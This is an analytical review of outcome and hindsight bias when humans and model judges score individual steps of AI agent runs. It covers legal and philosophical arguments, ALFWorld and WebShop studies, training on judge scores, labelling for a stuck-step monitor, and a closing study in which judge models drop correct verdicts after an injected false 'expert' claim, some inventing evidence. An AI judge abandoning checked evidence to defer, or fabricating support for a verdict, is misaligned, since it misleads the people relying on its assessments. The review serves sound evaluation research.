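The ratio for a single step of an agent's run will often be much closer to 1, because many later steps also affect the result. Suppose runs fail 55% of the time after an unreasonable step and 45% of the time after a reasonable one. A failure then raises the probability that the step was unreasonable from 50% to only 55%.

Wittlin also separates facts from standards. A jury has to find out what circumstances the decision-maker faced and then decide whether the conduct was acceptable in them. The outcome can help with the facts, but it has no bearing on the standard. In her example, a father who looks after his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing, which anyone can know. Whether he won doesn't help the court decide how much risk a prudent guardian may take. Similarly, once a judge accepts that the parser edit had a 60% chance of being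 right and was easy to undo, its failure can't help her decide whether an agent should act on such odds.

The facts were in dispute in *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case. A police officer had shot a driver dead and testified that the driver had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. A search found no weapon. A majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not have heard about the search result, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it was relevant to how the driver had moved and whether the officer was telling the truth. Wittlin sides with the dissenters, since an unarmed man is less likely to have moved as if he were drawing a gun. On her view, the jury could use the search result to work out what the officer had seen, but still had to judge the shooting by what he had seen at the time.

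In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) sets two conditions for this kind of inference about another person. That person may have been in a position to know the risk, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. A manufacturer sued over a dangerous product often meets both conditions.

He illustrates such an inference with two urns, one containing 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin and privately shows Group 1 a ball from it. If the ball is red, Group 1 should think it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one; if it is black, 25%. Group 2 knows that Group 1 has seen a ball but doesn't know its colour, so it should think each of these beliefs equally likely. The experimenter then puts the ball back and draws a red ball in front of everyone. This makes the urn more likely to be the mostly red one,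 so the private ball is more likely to have been red too. Group 2 should raise the chance that Group 1 saw a red ball from 50% to 62.5%. Its estimate of the probability that Group 1 gave to the mostly red urn before the public draw should therefore rise from 50% to about 56%, which is a correct use of later evidence.

The inference works only because Group 2 can't see the private ball. Sanchirico notes that the outcome would add nothing if the court could fully establish by other means what the defendant knew. Wittlin similarly notes that a witness's testimony about seeing a red car run a stop sign has little value once there is a video of the accident. An agent's log is like the video. If it is complete, it contains every observation the agent had received by step 4, whereas no court has such a record of what a physician or a police officer saw. Assuming that the judge knows what the actor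 knew is therefore much safer for agents than for people.

Logs still have gaps, since some omit the agent's reasoning and none lists what the model learned in training. Suppose the agent writes at step 9 that it had suspected the separator since step 3 but tried the parser edit first. The judge may then reasonably reconsider step 4, because the note is evidence about what the agent believed when it made the edit. She should be cautious, though, since the agent wrote the note five steps later, when it already knew that the edit had not been enough.

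How a run failed can be more informative than the fact that it failed. Wittlin contrasts a patient who has a sponge left in the abdomen with one who dies of a heart attack after surgery. The death is worse, but the sponge is stronger evidence of negligence, because careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind, while heart attacks can follow careful or careless treatment. The broken test in the failed version of the test repair is like the heart attack. The project-wide change at step 10 would have broken it whether the agent had reasoned well or badly at step 4, so the likelihood ratio for step 4 is about 1.

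Even when an outcome is relevant, the risk of bias may be a reason to hide it. American courts can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Wittlin would let juries hear about outcomes more often than they do now, but she would exclude an outcome when the case is close, the outcome is weak evidence and the bias is likely to be strong. These conditions will often hold when someone judges the decision quality of a step from a complete log.

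The size of the danger is uncertain. Wittlin cites an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which 24% of participants judging in advance thought a city should take a precaution against flooding, while 57% of those who knew a flood had occurred thought the city negligent for not taking it. Sanchirico objects that some of this difference may be rational, because the city had already been operating the drawbridge that caused the flood, and participants could reasonably infer that it had known more about the risk than they did.

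### Doubts about what the evidence supported

A judge who has seen everything the agent saw may still misread it. Hedden (2019) argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that this gives her another legitimate reason to learn from the outcome. He imagines an analyst who has all the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer, the other gives 0.001, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. If she then learns that an exposed person developed the cancer, she should become almost certain that the data had supported 0.999.

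Similarly, a judge reading an agent's log may not know whether an unfamiliar error message usually indicates an empty field or a wrong separator. If she later learns that the separator was wrong, she has some reason to think that the message usually indicates a wrong separator, and therefore that the agent should have checked it earlier.

One objection to revising a verdict is that reasoning alone determines what a body of evidence supports, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and would have nothing to learn from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner should sometimes doubt her reasoning, for example if someone tells her that her coffee probably contained a drug that causes unnoticed logical mistakes. Human and model judges make mistakes, so they should sometimes change their verdict on an earlier step after seeing the outcome, even if a perfect reasoner should not.

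Hedden warns that keeping the outcome from jurors may make their verdicts less accurate. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* answers his wider charge that psychologists have mistaken rational inference for bias, arguing that researchers often recognise the principles he relies on and use them in their explanations. Baron and Hershey, for instance, fixed the probabilities in their cases because they recognised these principles. Hedden accepts that people may shift their judgements further than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument shows that some shift can be rational, but the size of the shifts found in experiments needs a separate defence.

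### Doubts about one's own earlier opinion

Sanchirico defends using the outcome to infer what someone else knew, but he thinks it plainly irrational to use it to decide what one would have thought oneself. Dorst (2024), in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, extends Hedden's argument to this second case. He begins with an example about another person's opinion. You don't know whether Dorst likes broccoli, and you guess that his brother would put the chance at 60%. Dorst then tells you that he does. You should now raise your guess about the brother's earlier opinion, because the brother probably knew something about Dorst's tastes.

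Dorst argues that the same reasoning applies to your own past opinions. People are rarely sure exactly how confident they were about an uncertain event. If they also trust their judgement, they should expect to have been more confident in things that turned out to be true. Let X be the probability you gave to an event e, which you can't pin down exactly, and let 1ₑ equal 1 if e happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is your overall probability for e before you learn whether it happened, the definition of covariance gives

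E(X | e) − E(X) = Cov(X, 1ₑ) / p.

Trusting your judgement here means that X tends to be higher in the cases where e happens, which makes the covariance positive. If you then learn that e happened, your estimate of X should rise. Dorst concludes that anyone who revises opinions by Bayes' rule, is unsure of her earlier opinion and trusts it should show some hindsight shift.

The justified shift may be small, however. Suppose a judge is unsure whether, at step 4, she gave the agent a 50% or a 70% chance of success, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that her ratings are accurate, so that agents she rates at 70% succeed 70% of the time. Her best estimate of her earlier rating is 60%, which should rise to 61.7% if the run succeeds and fall to 57.5% if it fails. To justify a rise of 10 points, close to the average in Fischhoff's first experiment, she would have to be unsure whether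 her rating had been about 35% or about 85%, and few people are that unsure of an opinion they held recently.

On the discussion site LessWrong, readers of *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* objected that once someone has stated a forecast, there is no need to estimate what she predicted. If she gave probabilities in 2022 for the next American president, the correct answer to "what did you predict?" is to repeat those numbers. Adjusting them afterwards makes her look more accurate than she was, which makes her record harder to assess. Another reader denied that there is a "real" opinion behind the number a person honestly gives, and compared the argument to seeing the answers to an exam and claiming to have known them all along.

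Dorst replied that his result is a theorem, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions. In his view, most critics assume that people know exactly what they thought, which he calls a radical idealisation. He added that a later estimate is too high only if the first was accurate, and people who are unsure of their opinions will sometimes misreport them at the start.

The objection is right about recorded estimates. A judge who wrote down 50% after reading the prefix can look it up, so if she later remembers 65%, her memory is wrong. But she may still doubt whether 50% was the right reading of the prefix. Dorst's earlier paper *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018) argues that being uncertain about what opinions one should have is both rational and common. Such uncertainty gives her a reason to revise her assessment of the prefix without changing the recorded number.

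Dorst says people should not shift their estimate of their earlier opinion if they know exactly what it was, for instance because the objective probabilities were clear, or if they have no reason to trust that opinion. He also accepts that people may shift too far.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Success probability needs no opinion about the past, because a judge can estimate it separately at each point in the run. Write V(prefix) for the success probability at a given prefix. A step's progress, which Xi and colleagues define as the change in this probability, is then

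progress = V(next prefix) − V(prefix),

where the next prefix includes the step's action and its observation. At the end of the run, V is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Suppose V is 0.5 after step 8 of the test repair. Half the time, the agent opens the settings file at step 9, and V rises to 0.8. The other half, it reruns the test again, using more of its budget, and V falls to 0.2. The two changes are +0.3 and −0.3, so the expected progress is zero.

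This is true in general. The chance of success now must equal the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely each step is:

V(prefix) = Σ P(next prefix | prefix) × V(next prefix).

Subtracting V(prefix) from both sides gives an expected change of zero. This requires the agent to stay the same and the estimates to be calibrated, meaning here that each one equals the true chance of success given the prefix. If a developer switches to a stronger model at step 9, the estimate made at step 8 will be too low and the average change will be positive. If a judge is too optimistic, the average change will be negative. For example, if she starts every run at 0.7 and only half of them succeed, her estimates must fall by 0.2 on average by the end of the runs.

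Expected progress can be zero even when the agent is acting well, because V already reflects how this agent usually behaves. An agent that always takes the sensible step gets no credit for taking it again. A positive score means that the step, or the observation it returned, was better than this agent's average from that point. The score is therefore a poor measure of decision quality, which does not depend on what the agent usually does.

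### Why successful runs show progress even to an unbiased judge

The average change in V is zero only over all runs, and it changes when the runs are sorted by how they ended. If 100 runs reach step 8 with V at 0.5, and 50 then move to 0.8 and 50 to 0.2, the average change over all 100 is zero.

| V after step 9 | Runs that later succeed | Runs that later fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
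| Mean V after step 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Among the successful runs, the mean is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.68, so the average progress at step 9 is 0.18. Among the failed runs, it is −0.18. The judge in this example is perfectly calibrated and scored every step before she could know how the run would end. The averages differ because runs that improve at step 9 are more likely to succeed, so they make up most of the successful group.

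The size of the effect depends on how much V can change at a step. If Var is the variance of V(next prefix), given the current prefix, then

mean next V among successful runs = V + Var / V

mean next V among failed runs = V − Var / (1 − V).

In the example, Var is 0.09 and V is 0.5, which gives the same 0.18. A step that can't change the chance of success has no variance and shows no difference. An example is rereading a file when the agent has plenty of budget left.

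Over a whole run, the steps' progress scores add up to the final value of V minus its starting value. If a run starts at 0.5, the total must be +0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. Every successful run that was not certain to succeed at the start therefore has a positive total, even if some of its steps were foolish.

Courts see a similar effect, because only people who have suffered harm can sue for negligence. Wittlin points out that drivers who hit another car while changing lanes are more likely to have been negligent than drivers who change lanes in general. Some scholars want jurors to start from even odds for the sake of fairness, but she thinks a juror who is trying to find the truth should take this higher likelihood into account. Likewise, an engineer who reads only the logs of failed runs should expect more bad steps than in a random sample. But because all of those runs failed,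 she can't use failure to tell which logs contain a bad step.

A researcher can't detect outcome bias by comparing average step scores in successful and failed runs, because a judge who never saw the endings would also give higher scores in the successful runs. The researcher has to compare scores for the same step after the same prefix, so that the runs differ only in what came later.

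## How step scores change as a judge sees more of the run

Liu and colleagues had six model judges score steps in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. Each judge scored the same step several times, seeing more of the log each time. The researchers hid the success labels, so any change in a score came from the later observations or from what the judge inferred from them.

### Two views and two questions

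Three of the six judges are decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of generated text. They are JEV from TypeSafe AI, Decider v1.2 from Perplexity and GPT Decisions from OpenAI. The other three are general language models that answer the same questions. Two are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the model Decider is built on, and they differ in how the researchers read out the score. The third is GPT-6 Luna, the model GPT Decisions is built on.

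The researchers combined two views of the run with two questions. In the prefix view, the log stops at the judged action, before its result. In the hindsight view, the judge sees the whole run. The success question, which they call Value, is about the agent's chance of completing the task. The help question, which they call Progress, is about whether the action was useful.

Their first comparison starts from a mistake the same models make as agents. A model that must put a heated mug on a side table often puts the mug down cold if it is already holding it at the table. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent was at the destination but the object still needed cleaning, heating or cooling. When JEV chose the next action, it gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the step that had to come first. When the researchers shortened the goal to "heat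 a mug", JEV gave the required step 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the right step, but usually preferred the easier one when both were part of the goal.

The researchers then let agents continue from these situations, took the continuations that succeeded, and asked the judges whether the first action had helped. JEV's mean score was 0.41 in the prefix view and 0.59 in the hindsight view. Scores rose for all six judges.

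A further test covered all 2,849 actions in 167 of these runs. The judges answered the help question with more and more of the run visible, and the researchers ranked the actions within each run by score. In JEV's rankings, actions moved an average of 1.95 places from their prefix ranking when only the observation returned by the action was added, and 3.30 places when the whole run was shown. The runs averaged about 17 actions, and two unrelated rankings of 17 actions would differ by an average of about 5.6 places, so the later steps changed the order substantially but did not make it random. Because a single added observation can shift the ranking, a study should state exactly where its prefix ends.

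A change in ranking is not necessarily an improvement. Even random changes in scores increase the average shift, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much the ranking changes when a judge scores the same view twice. But the result does rule out the explanation that the judge only raised every score by the same amount in a run that looked successful, because that would have left the order unchanged.

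### The heated mug

In one of these runs, the task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent puts the cold mug in the cabinet, takes it out, heats it and puts it back. The table gives JEV's answers to the help question. The headings give the percentage of the remaining run that JEV could see.

| Step | Action | Prefix | With its result | 25% | 50% | 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
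| 1 | Look around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
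| 7 | Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 11 | Go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

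Opening the microwave scores lowest of the twelve actions when JEV sees only the prefixes. Its score rises to 0.66 when JEV also sees the next step, in which the agent heats the mug, and it ranks fourth when the whole run is visible. The second look around scores about 0.24 in every view, as it should, because the agent learned nothing new from it. Seven scores are higher with the whole run than with the prefix, and five are lower.

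JEV should not have needed the later steps to see why the agent went to the microwave, because the task asked for a heated mug and the mug was cold. Its low prefix scores for steps 8 and 9 therefore come from misreading evidence it already had, much as the agents did when they put cold objects down. Hedden describes this situation, in which later events properly correct a judge who has misjudged what the earlier evidence supported. A judge that reads the prefix better may benefit less from seeing the rest of the run.

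Step 6 is harder to explain in this way. Putting the cold mug in the cabinet contributed nothing, since the agent had to take it out again. JEV's score falls from 0.90 to 0.47 as later steps show this, then rises to 0.60 when the end of the run shows the hot mug going into the cabinet. That ending doesn't make the earlier step any more useful. JEV may have confused the two placements, or the successful ending may have raised the score. One score from one run isn't enough to tell which, but JEV still rated this mistake higher than the necessary trip to the microwave.

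### Why the success question stops separating steps

Liu and colleagues also checked the scores against two kinds of action that they could identify from the recorded environment state, without a judge. A milestone achieves a subgoal, such as heating the mug. A no-op leaves the environment unchanged and gives the agent no new information. They used 462 ALFWorld runs that each contained at least one milestone and one no-op, and gave JEV each run in full.

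| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops | Milestone minus no-op, within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.05 |
| Did this action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues explain the first row this way. Once the judge can see the run, the success question has the same answer for every action, which is the outcome. Suppose a judge reads the successful version of the test repair and treats the ending as the answer. It gives a success probability of 1 after the useful edit at step 4 and after each pointless rerun. The change in success probability is zero at every step, so the scores no longer measure progress.

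Strictly, however, the question is what would happen if the same agent carried on from that point. The chance of success can differ from step to step even when the judge knows how this run ended. After step 4 of the test repair, for example, it is the same in the successful and failed versions. A judge who answers 1 or 0 has replaced the chance at the time with the known result, which is hindsight bias in its original sense. The wording leaves some room for another reading, because a judge who can see how the agent continued may think the continuation is no longer uncertain. The researchers would need to report scores separately for successful and failed runs to show how far the judges copied the ending.

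The questions also differ in their instructions, since only the help question comes with warnings against letting later success or failure decide the answer. Those warnings may partly explain the larger gap for the help question, although telling people to disregard an outcome has had little effect.

Judges make many mistakes even when asked the help question. For a run with R milestones, the researchers took the R highest-scoring actions and counted the milestones missing from them. With the whole run visible, Decider missed 36.5% of the milestones and GPT-6 Luna missed 54.1%. The judges did worse at ranking the no-ops lowest, with Decider missing 57.1% of them and GPT-6 Luna 78.4%.

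### Real contribution or outcome bias?

Liu and colleagues say that scores rise with hindsight because later steps reveal contributions the judge had overlooked. The rise from 0.41 to 0.59 is weak evidence for this, because they measured it only on continuations that succeeded. In a successful run, a judge could raise its score for a useful first action either because it recognised the action's real contribution or because it was biased by the good outcome.

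Among successful runs, step scores also rise as an unbiased judge sees more of the run, because an action followed by success is more likely than average to have been useful.

Failed continuations would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the agent takes the cold mug to the microwave and heats it, then runs out of steps before reaching the table. The heating was still useful progress, so after seeing the whole run, a judge who tracks contribution should score it highly, while a judge with outcome bias should give it a lower score. Liu and colleagues had many failures to use, since JEV succeeded in only 19.0% of its own continuations from these situations, but they scored only the successes.

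The comparison of milestones with no-ops is better evidence. Both kinds of action come from the same run and share its ending, so subtracting one score from the other removes any outcome bias that shifts every score equally. The remaining gap of 0.36 suggests that JEV's answers to the help question track contribution. But milestones and no-ops are the easiest cases to tell apart, and most of the doubtful actions, such as a trip that turns out to be a detour, fall into the group of other actions. The researchers also report this gap only for judges who saw the whole run, so it can't show that seeing the whole run made the scores more accurate.

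### Training agents on the scores

Training results allow a comparison of the two views. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as an agent in ALFWorld and in WebShop, the simulated online shop. They started from GRPO, a training method in which the agent attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt's outcome compares with the others. They then added JEV's scores for individual actions:

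training signal for an action = outcome signal + 0.5 × (JEV's score − mean score in the attempts at that task).

JEV did not help the trained agent at test time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Scores added to the outcome signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Prefix, success question | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Prefix, help question | 78.3 | 66.6 |
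| Whole run, success question | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole run, help question | 82.9 | 71.4 |

With the help question, showing JEV the whole run adds 4.6 points in ALFWorld and 4.8 in WebShop. With the success question, it subtracts 9.7 points in ALFWorld and adds 0.6 in WebShop. The agent already learns from the outcome, so scores that only repeated it would add little. The better results with the help question therefore suggest that those scores contain information about individual actions.

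The gains also fit the researchers' account, which predicts that later steps should be most informative when an early action's use becomes clear only afterwards. On the ALFWorld tasks that must be done in order, such as heating a mug before putting it away, the agent trained with the help question and the whole run completes 86.8%, between 6.9 and 16.2 points more than the other three agents trained with JEV. On tasks that involve two objects in any order, it completes 65.3%, compared with 73.6% for the agent trained on prefixes with the success question. Outcome bias does not obviously explain this pattern.

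These results call for caution, partly because Liu and colleagues took the GRPO results from another paper, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of the improvement over them. In WebShop, even training on whole-run success scores beat GRPO by 11.5 points, although in ALFWorld such scores hardly distinguish one action from another. Liu and colleagues also tested each trained agent three times but do not report repeating the training. When Ma and colleagues trained the same small model three times in WebShop, the success rates of their comparison method had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Differences of four or five points between single training runs could therefore be chance. The ALFWorld result for ordered tasks is larger and is the best evidence in the study that hindsight reveals an action's real contribution.

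JEV's scores from the whole-run help question are cheap, at $22 to $30 per training run. However, the method needs finished runs, and the researchers say it suits training better than filtering actions while an agent is working.

### Teaching an agent to estimate progress from hindsight

Ma and colleagues use hindsight to teach an agent to estimate its own progress while it is still working. In a pilot study, they gave DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1 the same 256 WebShop tasks. Under direct assessment, each model estimated what percentage of the task was complete before choosing each action. Under retrospectively guided assessment, it first saw two successful runs from other tasks, which the same model had annotated with percentages after seeing the whole run and its final score.

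One of the random controls kept the example runs but replaced their annotations with random percentages and made-up reasons. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in runs with two random seeds.

| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4 | 42.8 |
| Direct assessment | 53.5 | 36.3 |
| Guided by examples with hindsight annotations | 59.6 | 47.3 |
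| Guided by examples with random annotations | 57.8 | 45.3 |

Another control, which replaced the live estimates with random percentages, also did worse than no estimate at all.

The comparison with random annotations best isolates the hindsight information, which gives an advantage of 1.8 points for DeepSeek and 2.0 for GPT-5.1, or about five tasks out of 256. For GPT-5.1, more than half of the gain over the first row also appears with random annotations. The much larger difference between guided and direct assessment could also be due to their inputs, since a model making a direct assessment saw the accumulated history and its own earlier estimates, whereas a guided model saw the task, the current page and the examples. The pilot therefore gives only weak evidence that the annotations themselves were informative, and Ma and colleagues say they did not establish the accuracy of the estimates.

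Their full method, RePro, adds training. One part of the reward encourages the agent's live estimate at each step, p̃ₜ, to agree with its retrospective estimate for the same step, pₜ:

agreement reward at step t = (0.2 / T) × (1 − |pₜ − p̃ₜ|),

where T is the number of steps and both estimates lie between 0 and 1.

This trains the live estimate towards a figure that depends on information the agent doesn't yet have. Suppose that, after the same history, the retrospective estimate is 0.7 in the 60% of runs that later succeed and 0.2 in the rest. The average is 0.5, but a live estimate of 0.7 earns a larger agreement reward on average, because the expected penalty on absolute distance is smallest at the median. If this were the only reward, the agent would learn to report the retrospective estimate for the more common outcome.

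Another part of the reward gives the agent 0.1 × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) for each step, which adds up to 0.1 × (p_T − p₁) over a run. The prompt for the retrospective estimates includes the final outcome and instructs the agent to start near 0 and, if the run succeeded, end near 100%. If the agent follows these instructions, every successful run earns a total of about 0.1 from this part of the reward, and the retrospective estimates affect only how that total is divided among the steps. The prompt also instructs the agent generally not to lower its estimates from one step to the next, which discourages it from recording a mistake as lost progress.

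The training increased task completion. On WebShop, the smallest model had a mean success rate of 76.2% over three training runs, compared with 65.8% for a version that gave progress estimates without the retrospective training. In a separate test on three model sizes, leaving out the retrospective part but keeping the initial examples lowered the best success rate by 4.7 to 6.6 points. Retrospective estimates can therefore be useful for training, even if their accuracy is unknown.

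Ma and colleagues write that "progress lacks objective ground truth in outcome-based agentic tasks". With no true intermediate values to compare against, they measure how much higher the estimates are in successful runs than in failed ones. The gap is 31.6 percentage points for the middle-sized model's retrospective estimates and 1.1 points for the comparison agent's live estimates. But the agent making the retrospective estimates knows the outcome and has instructions about how successful runs should end. The researchers also extend short runs to 15 steps by repeating the last estimate, so a purchase completed in five steps can add ten values near 100%. For both reasons, a large gap would appear even if the agent could tell nothing about the intermediate steps.

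### Hindsight in the instructions to judges

*What and When to Distill* (2026) also instructs its judge model to address the outcome. The judge reads a whole run and writes short guidance for training another model. The guidance must state in its first sentence whether the run succeeded or failed, then explain what went right or wrong. This is a reasonable way to draw lessons from a run but a poor way to assess decision quality, because explaining a known result tends to increase hindsight bias.

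Another study, *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), presents a method of the same name that turns the log of one attempt into advice for the next. It compares this method with two simpler ones that treat later events in opposite ways. Both score actions from 0 (effective or well justified) to −2 (severely harmful or misguided). In the first, a judge sees the whole run and must consider whether an action "was made redundant, undone, or invalidated by what followed". In the second, the judge sees the run only up to the action, without its result, and is told to "Judge the DECISION, not the outcome" and to name the evidence in that part of the run that justified the action. DENSE's own scorer follows neither rule exactly, since it judges an action within its subtask and sees the result that immediately followed.

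If the agent in the test repair later replaced the edited parser with a standard library, the first method would mark down the edit at step 4, while the second should give it full marks. Both scores would be correct, because the first method measures what the edit ended up contributing and the second measures the quality of the decision. Combining the two sets of scores would therefore mix different quantities, even though both run from −2 to 0.

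The researchers gave the resulting feedback to four agents, which tried the same command-line tasks again from the start. Neither method was consistently better:

| Feedback from | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run scoring | 44.6% | 62.1% | 73.0% | 47.9% |
| Prefix scoring | 42.7% | 65.4% | 73.0% | 46.8% |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of hindsight, because the whole-run judge scored all the actions together, while the prefix judge scored each action in a separate call. The agents also received the observations from the first attempt under both methods, so prefix scoring did not hide what had happened from them. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the separate calls cost about $0.12 per log, compared with $0.014 for whole-run scoring.

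Wei and colleagues may have unintentionally let a run's outcome influence their labels for stuck steps, which they used to train the monitor that decides when to switch to a stronger model. In the prompt in their appendix, they give GPT-5.2 the whole run and ask whether the agent became stuck. If the answer is no, the prescribed reply includes the summary "Agent completed task successfully".

An agent can fail without getting stuck, or get stuck and recover. In the successful test repair, the reruns at steps 5 to 8 are a stall, but the agent still finishes the task. Wei and colleagues also describe failures in which the agent loses track of what the user wanted but keeps taking plausible actions. For runs like these, none of the answers prescribed for GPT-5.2 is true in both parts. It may call a failing agent stuck because the alternative is to claim success, or it may treat signs of success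 as evidence that the agent never stalled. The researchers did not test whether the summary affected the labels. They repeated the labelling five times and counted a step as stuck if it was labelled stuck at least three times, but this would not remove an error that the prompt makes likely every time.

The monitor receives only the current step and up to five before it. According to the paper's main text, the labelling model used the same short windows, but this doesn't match the prompt in the appendix. If GPT-5.2 was given the whole run, some labels may depend on later events that aren't in the monitor's input. For example, a series of searches could be labelled "not stuck" because the last one found the right page, while an identical series in a failed run could be labelled "stuck".

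*Counsel* avoids this mismatch by showing its judge only the information the agent had at a step and what the agent then did. The judge doesn't see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. How the run continued therefore can't affect the labels, though they can still be wrong.

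## Whether the result itself moves the judge

Hiding the later steps, as *Counsel* does, keeps the ending from influencing a judge, but then researchers can't measure how strong that influence would have been. To measure it, they have to vary the ending that judges see while keeping everything before it the same.

### Matched endings

The test repair suits this purpose because its successful and failed versions are identical through step 9. One group of judges reads the successful version, another reads the failed one, and both answer the same question about the parser edit at step 4, for example how reasonable it was given what the agent knew. If researchers assign the judges at random, any difference between the average ratings comes from steps 10 to 12 or from chance. Comparing successful and failed runs in general can't isolate the effect of the result, because useful steps really are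 more common in runs that succeed.

Each human judge should see only one version, as in the 2023 bypass study. A model judge can rate both, as long as each rating comes from a separate call with no record of the other.

More groups of judges can help explain a difference in ratings. One group reads only the prefix, the log up to the edit at step 4, without the result the edit returned. Its ratings show whether success raises the score, failure lowers it, or both, which the bypass studies could not show. Two more groups read the same prefix plus an outcome label, either "the run succeeded" or "the run failed". The gap between their ratings measures the effect of knowing the result without seeing how it came about. Adding a neutral note of similar length instead of the label would show whether judges react to any added note.

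The first four steps are the same in both versions, so a judge who reads only those steps with the label "the run failed" sees the same text whether the label is true or false. A false label tests something new only if the judge also has evidence against it. The group given the false label should therefore read the whole successful log with a note that the run failed.

The ratings in this table are invented. They run from 0 to 10.

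| What the judges see | Was the edit reasonable, given what the agent knew? | Did the edit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Prefix and "the run succeeded" | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Prefix and "the run failed" | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Whole successful log | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Whole failed log | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Whole successful log and a false "the run failed" | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The first column shows that judges rated decision quality 2.0 points higher for the successful whole log than for the failed one, although the agent had the same evidence at step 4 in both. Compared with the prefix-only group, success raises the rating by 0.6 points and failure lowers it by 1.4. The labels alone produce a gap of 1.3 points, so most of the difference could arise without the judges reading any later step. The false label lowers the rating by 1.2 points even though the log shows the tests passing.

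A judge who is unsure how to read the prefix may have some reason to learn from the result, as Hedden argues. But the decision to make the edit was equally good in both versions, so two groups whose ratings of it differ by 2.0 points can't both be right. The agent's chance of success at step 4 was also the same in both versions, so differing estimates of it can't both be right either.

For realised contribution, the large gap in ratings between the labels may be justified, because a judge who knows only the result should think the edit more likely to have been needed after a pass than after a failure. The gap between the whole logs is harder to defend. Both logs show that the edit was needed to repair the test, so the two ratings should be equal if later failure does not erase earlier progress.

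Another pair of endings could justify different ratings of the same step, for example if the agent replaced the edited parser with a standard library in only one of them. Before collecting ratings, researchers therefore need to check whether the judged step contributed equally to both endings.

None of the studies below runs this test on agent logs, with human or model judges. In the closest study of human judges, anaesthetists rated the same care followed by either a temporary or a permanent injury. The closest experiments on model judges change a verdict, score or label but keep the work the same.

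### False verdicts on work the judge can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had the means to reject a false verdict. The judges had the agent's full log and tools to run code, query databases and inspect the files the agent had left behind. Each judge decided three times whether a run had succeeded, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers.

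The sentence always contradicted the judge, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on about 980 runs.

| Judge | No expert verdict | Expert contradicts only correct verdicts | Expert contradicts every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 47.0 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
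| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 |

The judge that was most accurate without the sentence became the least accurate when the sentence contradicted its correct verdicts. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Sonnet abandoned 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3 abandoned 77% on a set of database tasks, although the Qwen3 figure is based on just 47 verdicts.

In one database task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a table. The judge, which could query the finished database, confirmed that all 200 records were there but still failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Three people classified 97 such reversals. According to their majority labels, the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 73% of them, as in this example. It searched less thoroughly in 18% and invented evidence or a requirement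 in 9%.

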